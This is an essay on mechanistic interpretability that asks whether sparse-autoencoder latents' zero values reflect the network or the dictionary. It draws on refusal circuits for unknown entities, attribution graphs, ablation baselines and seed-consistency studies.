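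They then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction made the model decline nearly all of them, and preventing every part of the model from writing along that direction made refusals much rarer. But adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, even though the added vectors were about twice as long as the activation. So there is good evidence in Gemma that a signal for unfamiliarity promotes refusal, but less evidence that recognition suppresses it.

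Recognizing an entity may also help the model recall facts about it. Some attention heads extract facts about an entity from the last token of its name, and the known-entity direction increased their attention to that token. So a model could answer the Jordan question partly because it retrieved "basketball" more strongly, not only because its "can't answer" latents were inactive.

### Rare in text, normal in a chat

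Ferrando and colleagues discarded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens, so the rest are sparse by the usual standard. They can still be active most of the time in one setting, just as a latent for Python code can be when the text is Python.

Suppose a sample of a million tokens includes 1,000 at which a chat assistant is about to begin its reply, and 100 of those follow questions about famous people. A "can't answer" latent has the value 10 on 800 of the 1,000, including 2 of the 100 that follow questions about famous people. It also has the value 10 on 200 tokens elsewhere in the sample.

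| Tokens | Density | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Start of a chat reply | 80% | 8 |
| Start of a reply about a famous person | 2% | 0.2 |

The latent is usually zero across all text, so a zero there hardly needs explaining, but at the start of a chat reply it is usually active. On the Jordan prompt the latent is zero, so zero ablation changes nothing, and setting it to its all-text mean raises it by only 0.01. Setting it to its chat mean raises it by 8, which might well bring back the apology.

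The 80% is an assumption, though, and could easily be too high. By "active by default", Lindsey and colleagues mean that the chat format seems to be enough to activate these latents, not that they are active in most chats. If nine in ten users asked about things the model knows, known-answer latents could keep the "can't answer" latents at zero in most conversations, even though the chat format pushed them upwards every time. However common these zeros are, they need explaining because something is cancelling that push.

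### Do other models decline by default?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that the small model Qwen3-1.7B, unlike Claude, answers by default and declines only as an exception. On 784 factual questions, it declined 147 times and gave 402 wrong answers. Every refusal came on a question about events after the model's training data ended. One SAE latent, number 2191, was active on all the refusals. It promotes the word "As", which opens phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei searched the dictionary for a similar marker of wrong answers and found none. Llama 3.2 3B seems closer to Claude, since it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects that the difference comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

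Latent 2191 was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, and on about 63% of the refusals and wrong answers combined. So even if declining is a departure from the model's default, the latent is usually active on these questions. Failing to find a marker for wrong answers is also fairly weak evidence, since the SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied attention heads and MLPs, rather than latents, in ten models. The preference for answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the model ended up declining. The heads and MLPs that favoured declining mostly acted later, and were often too weak to reverse that preference.

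Llama 3.2 3B is one of those ten models. Its default is to decline if "default" means what the model usually does when it lacks the answer, but to answer if "default" means what the earlier layers favour. Both findings can be correct, but neither shows that the chat format by itself pushes the model towards declining, as Lindsey and colleagues claim for Claude.

### Why attribution graphs leave the silence out

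Ameisen and colleagues use the "can't answer" circuit as a counterexample to their assumption that inactive latents don't matter. In the graph for "Basketball", a "can't answer" latent at zero has no node, so the negative edges into it are missing too. The known-answer latents may still appear, but the graph doesn't show them suppressing the "can't answer" latent, which is one of the main things they do on this prompt. Researchers can add an inactive latent by hand if they already suspect that it matters, but this gives up much of the method's appeal, which is that they can explore a graph without a hypothesis.

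Combining many prompts doesn't solve the problem. To estimate how strongly a source latent s generally affects a target latent t, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed connection V between them by a measure of how active they are together:

weighted connection = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the source and target activations, and E is an average over the data. If the source always silences the target, one of the two is zero on every token, so their product and the weighted connection are also zero. The weighting therefore misses a source that always suppresses its target, though it still detects one that sometimes fails to. The weighting is useful because most of the raw connections among millions of latents link pairs that never occur together and have no effect on the model.

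One remedy is to compare two prompts and keep every latent that is active on at least one of them. The researchers found the "can't answer" latents this way, by comparing a prompt about Jordan with one about Batkin. The method works well if someone can think of the right second prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for silent latents that are only "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, the latent's pre-activation on the Jordan prompt is −1, and removing the −7 input raises it to 6, well above the threshold. But a latent with a pre-activation of 0.9 would qualify too if it had one negative input of −0.2, and there could be a great many like it. The search can also miss important latents. If known-entity latents supplied another −7, the pre-activation would be −8, and removing either input alone would leave the latent silent, as in the example of the forest fire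 with two causes.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, try to separate silence due to suppression from silence due to a lack of input. They measure how well the activation aligns with a latent's encoder direction, and how much negative input the latent gets from active latents. They count a latent as suppressed if both numbers are positive. But the activation already includes the suppressors' contribution, so the first number is the alignment that remains after suppression. The latent in the example would score −1 on alignment and 7 on suppression, so it wouldn't count as suppressed. The sum of the two numbers seems a better test, because it gives the alignment the latent would have had without the suppressors, which here is 6.

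Finding that a latent was suppressed doesn't show that its suppression affected the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares attribution graphs for pairs of prompts and marks the latents that go from active on one prompt to inactive on the other. Suppression of safety-related latents didn't predict whether the model's behaviour changed.

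### Change the default, or keep zero?

One response to the "can't answer" example is to let a latent's default depend on the context, as Hitchcock's account allows. At the start of a chat reply, the latent would be active by default, and its baseline would be its value on a prompt like Batkin's. Its inactivity on the Jordan prompt would then be a departure from the default, and setting the latent to 9 tests whether the departure matters.

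This test is sensible, but someone has to choose the context. The Jordan prompt belongs to the broad group of chat prompts and to the narrower group of chat prompts about famous people. In the narrower group the latent is at zero 98% of the time, so its silence is normal again. Defining the default as whatever the chat format produces by itself avoids counting, but it still treats the format as background and Jordan's name as the intervention. Someone studying why the model behaves differently in chats and in plain text would treat the name as background and the format as the intervention. The free-parameter objection to defaults therefore applies here too.

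The other response is to keep zero as the baseline for every latent and treat suppression as a separate cause. On the Jordan prompt, the known-answer latents are active. Setting them to zero raises the "can't answer" latent from 0 to 6, and the apology may return. The Karpathy mistake also fits naturally into this account, because known-answer latents cause it by being active without a known answer.

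This response treats the silence as a step between the known-answer latents and the answer, rather than as a cause that needs its own baseline. The answer "Basketball" does depend on the silence, since the model might have apologised if the latent had been at 9, and people who think absences can be causes may object for that reason. But the answer depends on the latent's value whichever value is called the default, and a researcher can test this by turning the latent on.

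Keeping zero seems the better choice here because researchers don't have to decide which chats count as normal. They do have to rerun the model after the ablation, because zeroing the suppressors of a silent latent has no effect along that path in an attribution graph that leaves the latent out. They may also have to zero several suppressors together, and they still need something like the Batkin prompt to identify which silent latent to watch. Lindsey and colleagues usually turned latents down by pushing them below zero, so their results don't settle whether zeroing the known-answer latents would be enough to bring the apology back.

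## Whether the zero belongs to the network or to the dictionary

The "can't answer" latents that are at zero when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" belong to a dictionary that researchers trained later, so it is imprecise to say that the model switched them off. Unless researchers splice the dictionary into the model, a latent's zero exists only in their description of it, whereas a ReLU neuron's zero is a number that the next layer receives.

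One objection is that training penalises or limits a dictionary's activity, so we should expect its latents to be mostly zero whether or not the network has an "off" state of its own.

Dorrell gives an example of how easily one can mistake a property of the SAE for a property of the network. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, where a larger SAE has separate latents for base64 digits and base64 letters. The training objective splits hierarchies like this one even if the network has a general base64 feature, for much the same reason that it produces absorption, so the split doesn't show that the network lacks the feature. In the limit of very wide dictionaries, the best solution has a separate latent for each ray of the data, meaning all the activations that lie in one direction. Widening the dictionary that far would make every latent zero on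 all but a small fraction of the data without changing the network.

### Moving the origin

The objection has a precise form. Take one latent with value a and decoder direction d, and call everything else in the reconstruction b. For any constant c,

b + a d = (b + c d) + (a − c) d

Subtracting c from the latent on every token and adding c d to the decoder bias therefore leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The table shows this for a latent that is 10 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

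| Description | Bias | Value on the 2% | Value on the 98% | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | b | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shifted up by 5 | b − 5d | 15 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Shifted down by 10 | b + 10d | 0 | −10 | 9.8 |
| Shifted down by 10, direction reversed | b + 10d | 0 | 10 | 9.8 |

All four descriptions reconstruct every token equally well. The rule that latents can't be negative excludes only the third. Of the remaining three, the first has the lowest sparsity penalty because its values are smallest on average and it has the fewest nonzero values. Dorrell gets the same result for the whole dictionary by solving for the best directions and bias. The reconstruction error then depends only on how each latent varies around its mean, so adding a constant to a latent can change only the penalty.

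Zero is a latent's usual value partly by construction. If 98% of the tokens had been at the other end of the line, training would have put zero there instead. Signed latents, such as those in AbsTopK, have no lower limit, so only the penalty determines where zero falls. A penalty on the size of the values puts it at the median, as with opposed pairs, while a penalty on the number of nonzero values puts it at the most common value.

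The choice of description also changes the effect of zero ablation, which depends on where the origin is. On a token where the latent is active, zero ablation moves the activation by −10d under the first description, by −15d under the second, and not at all under the last two. Mean ablation moves it by −9.8d under all four, because shifting a latent shifts its mean by the same amount. The choice of description doesn't affect resample ablation either.

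But every description still puts 98% of tokens at one point on the line and 2% at another. If the network's own activations bunch together like this, the larger group is special whatever number we give it. A threshold can also create such a group from values that were spread out, though, and we can't tell from the algebra which has happened.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

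If zeros came from the dictionary alone, a dictionary trained on a network with random weights should produce them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. Their SAEs keep 32 latents active per token and have 64 latents for each dimension of the activation. For Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the average latent is therefore zero on about 99.93% of tokens. The figure is the same for the random copies because the researchers fixed both numbers in advance.

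More surprisingly, the latents from random networks were often easy to interpret. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance.

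Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A latent that fires only on the word "knight" has a sensible zero, which means that the word is absent, but an untrained network has only passed on this fact about the text.

Heap and colleagues show how a network with random weights could preserve sparsity that is already in the text. Suppose a long list z records what is in the text, with nearly every entry at zero, and the activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions. If the next layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has new directions but the same z, with the same zeros.

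This supports one reply to the objection, which is that a dictionary is sparse because any given text involves few of the things its latents represent. Most texts don't mention Polish surnames, for example, so a latent for them should usually be zero. This reply attributes the zeros to the data instead of the training objective, but the network needn't have learned anything to preserve that sparsity.

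Sparse reconstructions are also fairly weak evidence of sparse causes. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through an untrained two-layer MLP and found that its outputs were only slightly easier to reconstruct sparsely when the inputs came from sparse features than when they were Gaussian noise. But the training objective can't make every latent sparse. Dense latents still form, and Sun and colleagues used a retraining experiment to trace them to the network's own activations.

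### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per dictionary. One baseline has random decoder directions that stay fixed during training, and another has random encoder directions. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

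| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test copies latent values from one word to another. After a successful edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. On an interpretability test, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

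The close match comes mostly from the soft-frozen dictionary, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component. That leaves a lot of room for learning in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen dictionaries reconstruct activations much less well and are worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

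The results still matter for zeros, because dictionaries with random parts can be just as sparse as trained ones. Interventions on them can also look meaningful: a frozen decoder with randomly chosen directions scored about 0.6 on editing. This limits one reply to the objection, which is that ablating a latent has specific effects on the real network and that this suggests the latent tracks something real. A specific effect alone isn't enough to show that it does.

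Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When the features varied in frequency, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The other latents in such a dictionary also have zero activations, but those zeros can't mean "feature absent" if the latents don't track any feature.

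### Training the dictionary again

A more direct test is to train a second dictionary on the same network, starting from different random weights. If a zero belongs to the network, it shouldn't depend on the dictionary's starting weights.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this for ablation effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and sampled 128 latents from each. Li paired each sampled latent with its closest counterpart in each of the other four SAEs, using a one-to-one matching of decoder directions, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

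Li set each latent to zero, separately set its partner to zero, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

| SAEs | Average density | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 9.0% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 3.6% | 41% | 33% |
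| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2.5% | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. This is much better evidence than the editing scores are that some latents track something beyond a single training run. Agreement was also higher in the sparser dictionaries, which is consistent with sparsity making zero a better default. But the settings differ in model, layer or width too, so sparsity may not be the reason.

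Two latents can have the same direction and still fail, because they may be zero on different tokens. At the layer where the ablation happens, the error between what two latents contribute is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. Suppose two latents point the same way and each has the value 10 on 100 tokens, but they share only 80 of those tokens. Then c and r are 1, ρ is 0.8, and the error is 0.4, above the limit of 0.25. In a separate check, Li kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders around, which changed where the zeros fell. None of the 640 pairs passed.

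There is less direct evidence for language models. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares activations, not the effects of ablation. It uses five SAEs trained on identical data from different seeds, in TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. Only about 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, but 29–31% had one with an activation similarity that high. Two latents can therefore be inactive on much the same tokens even though zeroing them removes different directions from the reconstruction. However, these SAEs are unusual because they have only 64 latents for a 64-dimensional activation, and 16 are active on each token.

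Suvorikova and colleagues also trained larger SAEs, with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, on three bigger models. They ranked latents by average squared activation. The lowest-ranked latents, which together supplied about 10% of the total, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between seeds. The highest-ranked ones, which supplied about half of the total, accounted for 16–29%. A latent can rank low because it fires rarely or because it fires weakly, and this analysis doesn't separate the two. Still, zero is most plausible as a default for rare latents, and their zeros may also be the ones that depend most on the seed.

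### When the data leave no choice

A dictionary is identifiable if, with enough data, every training run would give nearly the same directions and the same latent values, apart from the latents' order and sign. Nelson and colleagues prove that the latent values can differ even when the directions are fixed.

Suppose latents A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder can use two of them. The activation (8, 12) is exactly equal to both 8A + 12B and 6B + 10C, so latent A is 8 in one description and zero in the other, even though the activation is the same. A penalty on the sum of the latent values favours the second description, whose values add up to 16 instead of 20, but a limit on the number of active latents doesn't distinguish them.

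Nelson and colleagues show that a dictionary is nearly identifiable under four conditions. Reconstruction error must be low. For any two inputs, all the latents active on either one must have directions nearly perpendicular to each other, which rules out the example above. Latents must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together, and their values must vary enough within each combination.

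Real dictionaries don't seem to meet all of these conditions well enough. On artificial data with independent directions, a design with a more powerful encoder gave almost exactly the same active latents on every run. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested, but two runs shared only about 22 of the 40 active latents, slightly fewer than with ordinary TopK.

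Even perfect agreement between SAEs wouldn't show that the zero belongs to the network. The agreement could come from their shared training objective, just as two Celsius thermometers have the same zero because their makers followed the same convention. Some latents do recur across seeds, so their zeros aren't accidents of a single run.

### Does it matter that the network doesn't compute latents?

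Causal models often use variables that someone chose for convenience. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock describe a traffic accident. An engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and each needs a model with different variables. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that once someone has chosen a set, the world determines which equations hold among them.

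The result of ablating a latent is a fact about the network, even if the latent isn't part of the network and is only a convenient way to specify a change to an activation. The researcher chooses the direction and size of that change, but the network's later layers determine its effect.

Some choices of variables are still bad ones. Halpern and Hitchcock require that the values of different variables not be logically related. For example, a model shouldn't have one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, because nobody could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". Latents don't fit this requirement well. In a TopK dictionary, the encoder can't turn on an extra latent without turning another off. Since (8, 12) has two exact descriptions, changing A from 8 to zero while adjusting B and C to match doesn't change the network.

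The answer also doesn't justify a default. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge the worry that the default is a free parameter. The world determines what happens when an activation moves 10 units along d, but not which end of that move should be called zero.

They suggest testing a choice of variables by continuing to add more and checking whether the verdict stops changing. For latents, this would mean repeating an ablation with wider dictionaries and, by extension, with new seeds. Li's results suggest that some latents would pass this test but many would fail.

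### A default of the description

Zero is a default of the dictionary's description of the network, because the training objective puts zero at the end of each latent's range where its activations usually fall. A different objective could put it elsewhere. The zero isn't necessarily arbitrary, though, because some descriptions fit the network better than others.

One way to check whether a latent's zeros come from the network or the dictionary is to look at its pre-activations. Suppose they are between −0.5 and 0.5 on 98% of tokens and above 6 on the rest. Thresholds of 1 and 5 would then produce the same zeros, so the division between on and off is already present in the activations. If the pre-activations instead run smoothly from −3 to 10, raising the threshold from 1 to 5 would set the latent to zero on many more tokens, and the encoder is creating the division. In practice, overlapping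 features will blur the gap, and a gap could come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

Calling zero the network's default is harmless shorthand when a latent has a clear gap and ablating it has the same effect in dictionaries trained from other seeds. If a latent appears in only one of five training runs, zero is a default only of the dictionary that contains it.
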